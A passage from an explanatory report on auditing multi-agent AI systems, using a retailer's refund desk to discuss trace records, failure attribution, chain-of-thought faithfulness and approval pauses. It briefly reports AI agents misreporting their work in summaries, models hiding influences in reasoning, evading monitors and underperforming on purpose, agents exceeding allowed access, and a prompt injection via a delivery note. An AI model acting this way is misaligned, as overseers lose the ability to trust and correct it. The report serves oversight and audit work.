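If the records are complete, he starts from the payment service's ledger, where the claim number in the entry leads him to the run. The payments agent requested $240 after it received the policy agent's finding, "full refund allowed". The policy agent had correctly applied the rule for damaged goods to the summary it received, "coffee machine arrived cracked, customer wants refund". The orchestrator wrote that summary, and the trace shows that it had the customer's full message, which mentioned store credit. The orchestrator therefore introduced the error when it handed the claim to the policy agent.

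The records also show that a reviewer, Dana, approved the payment at 2.14 p.m. The retailer's register of agents lists the head of customer service as the owner of the payments agent. Dana's screen showed only an order number and an amount, so she could not see the store credit. The retailer should change her screen as well as the handoff.

Now suppose the framework didn't record what the orchestrator sent to the policy agent. The accountant can see only the customer's message and the output, "full refund allowed". The orchestrator may have left out the credit, or the policy agent may have received it and ignored it. The developers would fix the first fault by changing the handoff form and the second by changing the policy agent's prompt, but they can't tell which fix is needed.

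Suppose instead that every handoff is on record, but the agents and the shop's clerks all log in to the payment service through one account, and the approval is recorded only as "support team". The accountant can still find the orchestrator's mistake, but he can't tell which of a dozen people approved the $240. If he finds a payment with no matching run, he can't tell whether an agent or a clerk made it.

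### What a usable record holds

| Record | Example at the refund desk | What staff can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Run and parent identifiers | Run 7731, payments step started by the orchestrator | Which steps belong together and which step started which |
| Agent instance | Payments agent, copy 3 | Which of several identical agents acted |
| Versions | Model, prompt, tool definition and policy text | Whether a recent change came before the fault |
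| Input | Everything the agent received at that step | Whether the agent misread a fact or never had it |
| Tool call | `issue_refund`, order 48213, 240, and the confirmation number | What the agent requested and how the service replied |
| State change | Order status from "delivered" to "refunded" | What the action altered |
| Approval | Reviewer, time and contents of the screen | Who allowed the action, and on what information |
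| Delegated authority | One refund of up to $240 on order 48213 | Whether the agent had permission, and from whom |

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much the inputs matter. They collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems, had experts label the component and the step responsible, and then asked language models to find both. One method, in which an agent searches the trace for evidence, found the right step in 30 per cent of runs with the full trace, 19 per cent without the inputs, and 17 per cent when it also lacked the description of the task and the system. It named the right component less often too, but the drop was smaller, from 66 to 54 per cent. A log that contains only what the agents wrote will often show roughly where a run went wrong, but not at which step.

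### Who is behind the agent?

Reid and colleagues describe three gaps between an agent and a responsible person. One is the shared account. Another appears when an agent serves several people without recording who gave it each task. If 30 clerks use the same assistant to issue goodwill credits, its identifier won't show which clerk requested a $500 credit. The third appears when the company's identity system doesn't connect an agent to anyone, for example because its owner has left and nobody took over.

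Reid and colleagues advise organisations to give every running copy of an agent a lasting identifier and a named owner, and to manage it in the same identity system as employees. The agent should have its own permissions instead of using a person's login. They say mature standards already cover the technology, so for the retailer most of this is administrative work.

They also advise narrowing an agent's authority each time it delegates a task. For the coffee machine, the retailer's software could issue a permit for one refund of up to $240 on order 48213, valid for ten minutes. It would check the permit again at payment, in case someone had withdrawn permission. If the framework saves the permit in the trace, staff can see where the authority came from and whether the payment stayed within it.

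The permit also has to identify the request that started the run. Suppose the intake agent follows an instruction hidden in a delivery note and asks for a refund that the customer never claimed. The log for the payment step looks normal because the payments agent was permitted to make the call. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a component without permission gets another component to act for it. Staff can find the delivery note only if they can trace the refund request back to its source.

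### Nested records in OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open project that defines common formats for recording what software does. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. Each span has identifiers for itself, its trace, and its parent, the operation that started it. The project's conventions for generative AI add standard names for model calls, agents and tools. Part of a refund run might look like this.

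| Span | Parent | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| A | None | `invoke_workflow`: the refund desk takes the claim |
| B | A | `invoke_agent`: the orchestrator runs |
| C | B | `invoke_agent`: the payments agent runs |
| D | C | `chat`: the model proposes a refund |
| E | C | `execute_tool`: the software calls `issue_refund` |

Staff can trace the payment at E back through C and B to the customer's claim at A. If the agents run on different servers and the software fails to pass the parent's identifier to C, the payments agent appears to have started by itself, and staff can't trace the payment back past C.

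OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, for the conversation, and for both the model requested and the model that replied. Comparing the two model fields could reveal that a supplier had switched a general model name to a new version. But recording messages and instructions is optional and off by default. Without them, a trace might show that the payments agent ran but not what the orchestrator told it. Leaving them out protects customers' privacy, but it also removes the inputs that made such a difference to Chen and colleagues' results. The retailer will probably also need to add its own fields for approvals and delegated authority.

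Many companies keep only a sample of their traces to save storage. If the retailer kept traces for one run in ten, it would have no trace for nine out of ten wrong refunds, so it should keep the trace of every run that can move money.

The conventions are still unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026, and that on 21 August they still had "Development" status and no official release. Field names can therefore change. According to Greptime (2026), one earlier version replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. A search for the old name would miss every run recorded under the new one. The retailer can use the conventions now, but it should save their version number with each trace.

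### Protecting the record without keeping too much

An employee hiding a mistake might edit the log, and so might a faulty agent with access to it. The retailer should therefore let the framework add entries but deny agents permission to change them. To detect edits, the software can give each entry a fingerprint calculated from its contents and the previous entry's fingerprint. If someone changes $240 to $120 in entry 500, that entry no longer matches its fingerprint. Recalculating the fingerprint breaks the match at entry 501, and so on to the end of the log.

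Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so the software should send the latest fingerprint each hour to a separate system that this person can't edit. Even then, the fingerprints only protect entries already written to the log, so they won't reveal a refund that was never logged.

A complete trace also contains customers' names, complaints and purchases. Paduraru and colleagues suggest storing only identifiers, fingerprints and arguments with the sensitive parts removed. That would limit the damage from a leak, but it would not be enough in the store credit case. The identifier proves which customer message the orchestrator received, but the accountant has to read the message to find the $120.

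The retailer can instead keep the text in separate storage that few people may open, and put a reference and a fingerprint in the trace. When the software deletes the text, the chain of fingerprints stays intact. For short items such as postcodes, the software should add a random value before calculating the fingerprint and delete that value together with the text. Otherwise, anyone could calculate the fingerprint of every postcode and look for a match. The reference must point to the version the agent read. If an order was "in transit" on Monday and "delivered" on Tuesday, an agent that correctly refused a refund on Monday will look wrong to someone who opens only the current record.

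How long to keep the text depends on how late mistakes are discovered. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs probably doesn't apply to this desk, so the retailer can base the period on its own complaints. If nearly all disputes arrive within 90 days (an invented figure), it could delete the text after 90 days and keep the rest of the trace for a year. At 1,000 requests a day, a thief who broke into the stored logs would find 90,000 conversations instead of a year's 365,000. However, staff might never explain an error discovered in the fifth month.

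### When nobody can name the decisive step

Reid and colleagues describe three ways causal attribution can fail. The record may be incomplete, as with the missing handoff. The record may be complete, but the decisive step may be hard to identify. Or there may be no decisive step, because many individually reasonable actions together caused the harm.

Even with a complete record, the step blamed for a failure can depend on how the decisive step is defined. Suppose the desk has a reviewing agent that must compare each finding with the customer's message, and it also overlooks the store credit. One common definition picks the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, which here is the orchestrator's summary. If a later agent has an explicit duty to catch such a mistake, Chen and colleagues instead pick the step where that agent fails to do so. By their rule,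 the reviewing agent is responsible.

The retailer should record both, because it has two faults to repair. A note that the reviewing agent made a mistake wouldn't be enough. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that failures labelled "incorrect verification" had five kinds of origin. In some, the checker accepted an invented fact. In others, it repeated a wrong decision from the same inputs or, after a faulty handoff, checked the solution to the wrong task. Each needs a different repair.

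A desk can lose money even when no agent makes a mistake. Suppose the intake agent doesn't ask for a photo when an item costs less than $50, the policy agent accepts a claim if nothing in the record contradicts it, and the payments agent pays amounts under $50 without further checks. Each rule saves honest customers time, but together they let anyone collect $49 by claiming that a kettle broke. Changing any one of the rules would stop the loss. The "earliest step" definition would select the intake agent only because it acts first.

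Reid and colleagues say such harm can only be attributed to the participating agents together. They recommend assigning accountability to roles beforehand, so that it doesn't depend on later finding a single step that caused the harm. At the refund desk, the head of customer service could be accountable for how the rules interact, and each agent's owner for that agent's prompt and permissions.

### How well can software find the faulty step?

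Staff would save a lot of time if a language model could read the traces and identify the faulty step. Zhang and colleagues tested this in 2025 with the Who&When benchmark, which contains 184 failed runs, 58 from a hand-built team of agents and the rest from teams assembled by software. People labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure, and language models tried to identify both from the logs. The best scores were 53.5 per cent for the agent and 14.2 per cent for the step.

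Some of those labels were doubtful. The logs contained only the agents' outputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that nobody could reliably find the cause from these logs in at least 21 per cent of cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also reports a software crash in 26 of the 58 hand-built runs. In 25 runs, the surrounding software supplied the final answer instead of an agent, but the failure was attributed to the orchestrator in four of these and to another agent in 21. An agent may have erred before the crash, but a developer who trusted the label might rewrite a prompt and leave the crash unrepaired. The retailer's traces should therefore include the framework's errors and restarts.

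Results have improved since. Given full traces and the correct answer to each task, Chen and colleagues' best method for reading traces identified the right component in 65.9 per cent of runs and the right step in 30.3 per cent. Letting it rerun parts of the system raised these to 66.7 and 33.3 per cent. Initial agreement among the experts who labelled the runs was also imperfect, at 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

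Long traces also make it harder to find the cause of a failure. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a filter that picks out unusual parts of a run and passes only those to the language model. Across six methods, the filter reportedly improved accuracy by 11.2 per cent for identifying the responsible agent and 7.7 per cent for identifying the responsible step.

The highest of these scores come from models trained for this task. *ASCon* (2026) reports 81.6 per cent for identifying the agent and 63.9 per cent for identifying the step on coding, mathematics and agent tasks. It used different runs from those Chen and colleagues used, so the figures don't show which method is better.

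Training requires many failures with known causes, and the easiest way to get them is to cause them deliberately. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run and then inserting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, it includes only errors that changed the outcome from success to failure. Its labels are therefore far more certain than labels based on a reader's opinion of what went wrong.

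However, inserted errors can leave traces that natural errors don't. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs, in which an agent plays a text game. In 310 of them, the agent's written reasoning stopped straight after the inserted error. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, regardless of its content, was right 99.7 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which had no special training, scored between 56 and 59 per cent.

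Models that Xu and Gao trained on these runs scored at least 99.7 per cent, but they had learned to identify where the text stopped. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 percentage points, while those of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9.

On another benchmark, a trained classifier found 78 per cent of inserted errors but only 31 per cent of natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48 per cent of the inserted errors and 55 per cent of the natural ones. The inserted and natural errors came from different kinds of task, which may explain part of the gap. Before buying such a tool, the retailer should still ask for its score on natural failures and try it on wrong refunds that staff have already explained.

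If a tool found the faulty step 30 per cent of the time, it would identify the cause of about three of the refund desk's ten wrong refunds a day. The desk would gain little, because a person can read a ten-step trace in a few minutes. The tool could be more useful for runs with hundreds of steps, where it can suggest where to start reading.

### Changing one thing and running the claim again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that investigators can't tell from a finished transcript whether something caused a failure or merely happened alongside it. They want investigators to restore the system to a point partway through the run, change only what the agent saw, and let the run continue.

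For the store credit case, the developers restore the desk in the sandbox to the moment before the policy agent received the summary. They run it 20 times with the original summary and 20 times with a corrected summary that mentions the $120. If the desk overpays in 19 of the original runs and one of the corrected runs (invented figures), leaving the $120 out of the summary almost certainly caused the error. If it still overpays in 12 of the corrected runs, the policy agent often fails to account for store credit even when the summary mentions it, and a better handoff would solve only part of the problem.

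The restored system has to match the original closely enough. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with 24 saved states of a simulated system whose tools failed at random. They used a fixed program instead of a language model. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved state lacked the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and once they saved and restored that too, every copy matched. Comparing copies only with each other would not have revealed the fault, so investigators should also compare them with an unaltered run.

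A retailer that rents its model usually can't reproduce a run exactly, so the example uses 20 runs of each version. The retailer also has to restore any data the error changed, such as a customer's record that gained a false "gold member" note.

### Can someone who didn't build the desk explain what happened?

The developers know the desk so well that they may fill gaps in a trace from memory. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest sampling finished runs and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where someone could have intervened. The organisation then measures how accurate the reviewers were, how long they took, which handoffs they missed and how confident they felt.

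The retailer could draw 30 runs, including small refunds, refusals, approvals above $200 and runs that ended with a clerk. It gives the traces to two people from another department, who work separately and may not ask the developers anything. For each run they write down:

- which agent requested the action, and what it had received;
- which versions of the prompt and the policy applied;
- who approved the action or which rule allowed it, and what that person could see;
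- the last point at which someone could have stopped it.

The answers need to be checked against correct ones. Ten of the 30 could be sandbox runs in which testers planted a fault, so its origin is known. For the other 20, a developer with access to the whole system can prepare the correct answers beforehand.

Suppose the reviewers explain 24 of the 30 runs correctly, in 12 minutes on average, and find 81 of the 90 handoffs (invented figures). If all nine missing handoffs are between the orchestrator and the policy agent, the framework probably isn't recording that connection. If they are scattered, the traces may be complete but hard to read. The reviewers' confidence also matters, because a reviewer who is sure of a wrong explanation will have the wrong part repaired instead of asking for help, as an unsure reviewer would.

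As with the other tests, the retailer should set the pass marks first. It might require reviewers to connect every payment to a named approver or rule within 15 minutes, and to find the origin of at least eight of the ten planted faults. Reviewers can use any reasoning the model writes in the trace for leads, but they shouldn't accept it as proof of why the agent acted.

### Matching every payment to a record

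Reviewers can't reconstruct a run that left no trace, and a sample of traces will never include one. To find these runs, the retailer has to start with the records of the systems that the desk acts on. Every night, a program compares the payment service's ledger with the traces, matching the claim number, order and amount. It also checks the mail server's list of sent messages and changes in the order database against the traces.

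Suppose the ledger shows 703 refunds in a day and the traces show 701, of which 700 match. Three payments then have no trace. A clerk may have made them by hand, the software may have paid someone twice, or an agent may have used a route that the framework doesn't log. The one trace without a payment may belong to a customer who has received a confirmation but no money. To test the comparison, a tester makes a payment outside the desk in the sandbox and checks whether the program reports it the next morning.

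Records make later investigation possible. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the research organisation METR could reconstruct much of what the agents had done. But someone has to notice an incident before anyone can investigate it. In another case that year, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the access became known only after a delay.

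The payment ledger wouldn't show that an agent had strayed onto another organisation's website. To detect this, the retailer needs a list of every outside connection from the servers that run the desk, recorded by equipment the agents can't control. The nightly program can compare that list with the tool calls in the traces and alert staff to any connection that no tool call explains.

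## Do an agent's explanations show why it acted?

Even a complete trace can't prove that the policy agent refused a refund because of the 30-day rule, since the agent might have approved the same claim from a politer customer.

### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose a customer asks for $80 back on a toaster delivered 34 days ago, and the desk refuses. An "explanation" of the refusal could mean three things, each useful for different questions. It could be the record of the run, which the retailer's software writes. It could be the reasoning text, often called the chain of thought, which the model writes before it acts, such as "delivered 34 days ago, limit is 30, refuse". Or it could be an account that an agent writes afterwards, such as an email to the customer or an answer to an accountant's question.

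| | Customer | Auditor | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of the run | Which order and which rule did the desk use? | Did the desk take the required steps, and who approved them? | Where did a wrong value enter? |
| Reasoning text | Little that she needs | Did the model mention something it should have ignored? | How might the model have misread the policy? |
| Account given afterwards | Why was I refused, and what can I do about it? | Does what the company told her match the record? | Where should I start looking? |

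The reasoning text may be missing, or the supplier may provide only a summary. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used programming agents. Only 11.5 per cent of the sessions contained separate reasoning text, and the typical passage was 40 characters.

The customer mostly depends on the agent's explanation. If the email gives her delivery date as the reason for the refusal, but the agent would have made an exception for a politer message, she will check the date when she should be complaining about unequal treatment.

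### Changing the date, then the tone

An explanation is faithful if the reason it gives influenced the action, even if that reason is a bad one. For example, "I refused because she was rude" is faithful if her rudeness influenced the refusal.

Nobody can read the cause of a decision directly from a model's text. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness through a practical test that changes one factor, then compares whether the decision changed with whether the explanation mentions that factor.

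For the toaster, the tester restores the claim in the sandbox and changes only the delivery date, so the customer writes 24 days after delivery instead of 34. She runs each version 20 times. If the desk refuses the claim in all 20 runs at 34 days but in only one at 24 (invented figures), the date influenced the decision, though other things may have too.

If the desk still refuses 19 of the 20 claims at 24 days, the date made little difference. The agent may have given a false reason, or the policy may have another ground for refusal, such as a ban on returning clearance items. The tester should therefore choose a claim that the policy would allow if the date were different.

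Next she puts the date back to 34 days and makes the customer's angry message polite, as in the consistency tests, but this time she also checks the reason the desk gives. If the desk refuses both versions every time, tone probably has little effect on this claim. It might still matter in a borderline case, and so might a factor that nobody has tested. If the desk refuses all 20 angry messages and only 13 of the polite ones, tone matters but the email didn't mention it. The stated reason is then true but incomplete, because the agent sometimes makes exceptions to the 30-day rule for polite customers.

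A tester can also replace one step of an agent's reasoning with a contradictory one and let the agent continue from there, as *Project Ariadne* (2026) describes. If the agent still refuses the toaster after the tester changes "over the limit" to "within the limit", that step probably had little effect on the decision. A retailer that rents its model usually can't edit the reasoning, so changing the claim is more practical.

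*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) points out that a pair can't fail this kind of test if the decision doesn't change. Counting such pairs therefore inflates the score. For example, if a tester compares 1,000 pairs of claims that differ only in tone, the decision might change in 20 pairs, and the agent might mention tone in five of those. Counting every pair gives 15 failures and a score of 98.5 per cent, but the agent mentioned tone in only 25 per cent of the pairs where the decision changed. With just 20 such pairs, the true rate could be from about 9 to 49 per cent. The tester should also run 1,000 pairs of identical claims, since some decisions will differ even when nothing has changed.

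### Hints that models follow without mentioning them

*Mind the GAP* (2026) summarises early experiments that planted a hint in the user's message and checked whether the model mentioned it. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that reasoning text could be systematically unfaithful. In 2025 Chen and others (not the group that studied failure attribution) found that the rate at which models mentioned a hint they had used was often below 20 per cent.

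At the refund desk, much of the information comes from tools. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether the source of information makes a difference. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with material that revealed the user's own leanings. The same material was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They analysed only cases where the model took no firm position without the material.

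Between 43 and 58 per cent of answers followed the user's preference, depending on how the material arrived. Gema and colleagues then counted how often the model wrote in its reasoning that it was tailoring the answer. All 15 models did so less often when the preference came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. Models were also less likely to mention the tailoring when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when they received a summary.

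An auditor will mainly want to know how often a model follows such a hint without writing that it is doing so:

unstated influence = share of answers that follow the hint × (1 − share of those that mention it).

If half of the desk's decisions followed an irrelevant note in the customer's record, and the agent acknowledged this in its reasoning for 60 per cent of those decisions, the rate of unstated influence would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent of all decisions. In the experiment, this rate was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results than for user messages.

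Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored 0.71 to 0.73 at distinguishing the tailored answers from others, where 0.5 is chance. When the preference came from a tool, giving Luna the reasoning text as well as the answer did not detectably change its score.

These were matters of opinion, whereas a refund agent has a written policy to apply. The researchers also wrote the tool calls in advance and used a language model to label the reasoning. The exact rates therefore won't apply to refunds, but the effect was in the same direction in every model. The retailer can run its own version by adding "complains often" to some customers' records and checking whether decisions change and whether the reasoning mentions the note.

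Changing the instructions doesn't reliably fix this. When Gema and colleagues told the models to say how each source had shaped the answer, the gap in unstated influence between tools and user messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because unstated influence from user messages increased. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points.

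### Explanations that help to predict

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that tests using planted hints make models' explanations seem less faithful than they are, because such tests look only for failures. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case.

They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, yes-or-no questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted its answer for a patient who differed in one or two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers did this for 7,000 pairs of cases and measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

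gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rose from 70 to 76 per cent, the gain would be 0.06 / 0.30, or 20 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, and the researchers reached the same conclusion when they replaced the explanations with reasoning text. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. So these explanations probably contain some information that an outsider can't supply.

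But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved.

Both sets of results can be true. An agent may correctly cite the date as the reason for most refusals, which helps staff predict the next one, and still leave out the effect of a customer's tone. The retailer can use explanations to learn the desk's usual criteria, but it has to test for improper influences directly.

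### Shorter reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

Reasoning text may also become less informative as models change. According to Gizmodo, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called reasoning text a valuable but "fragile" way to watch over agents. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that GPT-6 Astra had lower monitorability than GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another model, can work out from the available text what a model did and what influenced it.

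In some of the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testers added a hint and asked a monitor whether the hint had influenced the answer. In others, the monitor had to identify the steps a model had taken or a property of its output. Astra scored lower than Sol for most reasoning lengths, mainly because it wrote less and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra's reasoning was longer.

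In a test with health questions, adding a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. An auditor who read only Astra's reasoning would have missed these references to the opinion, so the retailer should keep both the reasoning and the final answers.

A monitor that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors that could also read the reasoning did substantially better than those limited to actions. OpenAI also reports that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when testers push it to.

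Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that repeats some of the model's internal calculations so it can do more work between written words. It also reports that several safety experts feared other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. This is a forecast, but it gives the retailer a reason to repeat its faithfulness tests with each new model.

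### Accounts written after the work

If an accountant asks the policy agent on Friday why it refused a claim on Monday, the model has to work from the text the software gives it, like any other reader of the trace. Its answer may be sensible without reporting what influenced the decision.

Summaries written at the end of a session also omit most of what an agent did. In the programming sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, agents made 355,942 tool calls, and a final summary mentioned about one action in eleven. A model that read only the summary could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the action log. Neither figure depended on whether a person later had to correct the work, so a fuller summary wasn't evidence of better work.

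A good summary should leave out most routine steps, so these omissions aren't errors in themselves. More worryingly, the further an agent's actions departed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan. If the payments agent plans a refund and an email but the refund fails, the retailer should check that the agent's summary doesn't report both as done.

The researchers also tried and failed to measure how many of the agents' claims were false. In a sample of 99 claims, the model they used as a checker accepted 66, while a person who read the same logs accepted 36. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion about how often agents make false claims. The disagreement between the two checks is another reason to check a claim such as "refund sent" against the payment ledger.

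### When no agent knows the whole reason

When several agents handle a request, each can explain its own decision faithfully and the customer can still get the wrong explanation. For example, a customer requests a refund for a broken toaster that arrived nine days ago, but the intake agent picks the customer's other toaster, as in the earlier coffee machine example. The policy agent refuses because that toaster arrived 34 days ago. Its explanation passes the test, because the agent grants the refund when testers change the date to a more recent one.

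A condition can also get lost in a handoff, as the store credit did earlier. If the policy agent writes "refund allowed once the toaster is back" and the orchestrator passes on only "refund allowed", the payments agent pays without waiting for the toaster. If asked why, it truthfully answers that the policy agent allowed the refund. No agent's explanation mentions the missing condition, because the payments agent never saw it and the orchestrator didn't notice dropping it.

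Tone can affect the decision in the same way. The orchestrator might summarise an angry message as "customer demands refund" and a polite one as "customer reports fault". If the policy agent treats these summaries differently, its explanation can't mention the customer's tone because it never read the original message. Testing each agent separately could miss this, so the tester has to change the tone of the original message and run the whole desk. If the decision changes, she compares the handoffs to find where the two runs first differ.

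Reid and colleagues add that messages between agents may drift beyond what people can read. The structured handoffs described earlier would reduce this risk.

### Decision records

A structured decision record replaces a paragraph of reasons with entries that someone can check. Here is one for the toaster.

| Entry | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Toaster, $80 | Customer's message and the order found by `look_up_order` |
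| Days since delivery | 34 | Delivery date in the order record |
| Rule | Returns within 30 days | Policy version in force that day, returns section |
| Exceptions considered | None applies | Policy agent's judgement |
| Decision | Refuse | 34 is more than 30 |

The form alone doesn't make the explanation faithful, because a model can fill it in correctly but base its decision on something else. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on tasks where a checklist or similar record fully determines the answer. In one task, the model graded a chemistry answer by filling in a rubric and adding up the points. The researchers then changed some entries and asked for the result again.

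On a fact-checking task, the models' verdicts agreed with their own checklists 72 per cent of the time on average, but only 49 per cent agreed both before and after the edit. The largest model, from the Qwen family, fell from 74 to 16 per cent on a program-tracing task, probably because it worked out the answer from the program instead of the edited trace. Models were also generally worse at following corrections than edits that introduced errors. A clerk who corrects the delivery date on the form therefore can't assume that the agent will change its decision.

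Stronger instructions helped little. When a separate tool calculated the answer from the record, the gap fell below 3 percentage points in most cases. Somov and colleagues think many of the failures came from difficulty with the calculation rather than from ignoring the record. Whichever the cause, ordinary code at the refund desk should compare 34 with 30 and issue the decision. "Over 30 days" is then the actual reason for the refusal, if the date is right. Code can't decide whether a crack is damage or wear, so that entry still needs the tests above.

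The evidence entries need checking too. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) describes software that breaks a task into requirements and compares how the agent acted on each one with the evidence in the trace. Every piece of evidence must point to a particular place in the trace. People and models judged the resulting explanations more faithful and complete than those from a model simply asked to explain the trace.

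The method accepts an agent's own statements as a separate kind of evidence. The retailer should be stricter and require a tool result for every date and amount, or an agent could invent a delivery date and then cite itself. Even a proper citation shows only that the evidence supports the decision. The tester can check whether the decision depends on that evidence by removing the delivery date from the order record. If the agent still refuses because the claim is "over 30 days", its decision doesn't depend on the recorded date. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), a paper on money-laundering alerts, reports that adding broadly similar checks raised the score on an evidence-removal test from 0.57 to 0.76.

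### Reasoning text or enforced rules?

One view is that reasoning text is useful, though incomplete, evidence. The prediction results from Mayne and colleagues support this, as does OpenAI's finding that monitors do better when they can read the reasoning. OpenAI adds that actions alone may not distinguish an honest mistake from deliberate underperformance. On this view, a bank that uses an agent to assess loans should keep the reasoning, search it for improper factors such as nationality, and avoid models that write too little reasoning to check. The bank would have grounds to investigate if it found a suspicious passage, but finding none wouldn't prove that the decision was fair.

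The opposing view is that assurance should rest on recorded actions and on rules that software enforces. A model can state the right concern and still act against it. *Mind the GAP* has a measure for runs in which the agent identifies a risk in its reasoning but makes the forbidden call anyway. Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques depend on properties of current models that may not last, and OpenAI itself calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. On this view, the bank's agent could extract income and debts from documents, but code would apply the lending rule and a person would decide the cases the rule doesn't cover.

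There is a stronger case for using enforced rules than an agent's explanations to decide whether it may act. The check that stops a $2,400 refund on an $80 toaster works regardless of what the agent wrote beforehand. Reasoning text is more useful afterwards, when staff want to know why the policy agent keeps misreading dates, and discarding it would make that harder to find out.

The choice is harder when nobody can write the rule, as when an agent judges which job applicants would suit a team. The employer can still test the agent without relying on its explanations, by changing only the applicant's name or sex in a large set of applications and counting how many decisions change. That test covers only the factors it varies, so a person should make the final decision, and should read the application before reading the agent's reasons for accepting or rejecting it.

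## Can people stop the system in time and undo what it did?

Enforced rules stop only the faults that someone foresaw. The $200 rule missed split claims until the retailer changed it to count all refunds on an order, and the next gap in the rules may appear only after the desk goes live. Staff then need intervention points, which are places in a run where a person or an automatic rule can block, change, pause or reverse an action.

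### Where someone can step in

The refund desk has four such points. The time limits are invented.

| Point | Who acts | What they see | Time available | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The agent's owner sets limits and the software enforces them | The agent's tools and permissions | Days | The agent gets no new permissions |
| Before a refund above $200 | A reviewer | The customer's message, the order, the policy rule, and earlier refunds or credit | Four hours | The refund stays unpaid and goes to a second reviewer |
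| During the run | The shift manager, or the $5,000 hourly ceiling | Running agents and refunds paid in the past hour | Seconds | The ceiling suspends refunds without her |
| After the run | An accountant | The payment ledger and the trace | Perhaps a day, before the money is hard to recover | The retailer bears the loss |

If nobody answers a request to approve a refund, the refund should stay unpaid, because a late refund usually does less harm than a wrong one. When waiting would do more harm than acting, the software should act first. For example, if an agent has just paid the same customer six times, the software should suspend the agent and then ask the manager.

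The desk sends its confirmation email straight after the refund, which leaves staff no time to intervene. The retailer can give them time by holding every email for ten minutes. If the shift manager stops the desk at 2.05 p.m., she can still delete every email written since 1.55.

### How a framework pauses a run

A pause has to take effect after the model requests an action and before the software carries it out. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* explains how its Agents SDK does this. When the payments agent requests a $240 refund, the SDK checks whether the tool needs approval. If it does, the SDK records the request without executing it and returns a list of pending approvals to the retailer's application. The application can save the run's state in a database, so no server has to keep running overnight. Once Dana, the reviewer, has decided, the application loads the saved state, adds her decision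 and resumes the run where it stopped. If she refuses, the model receives a rejection message.

This also works for agents that other agents have started. But the SDK has an option that approves a tool for the rest of the run. If Dana chose it for `issue_refund`, a second refund in the same run would go out without review, so the retailer should leave that option off her screen.

LangGraph also saves the state, then waits indefinitely, according to LangChain, the company that develops it. The retailer therefore has to program the four-hour limit itself. LangGraph signals a pause by raising an exception, which is also how programs report errors. If the developers wrap the approval request in a general error handler, the handler catches the exception and LangGraph never pauses. The refund might then fail or go out without approval, depending on what the handler does next.

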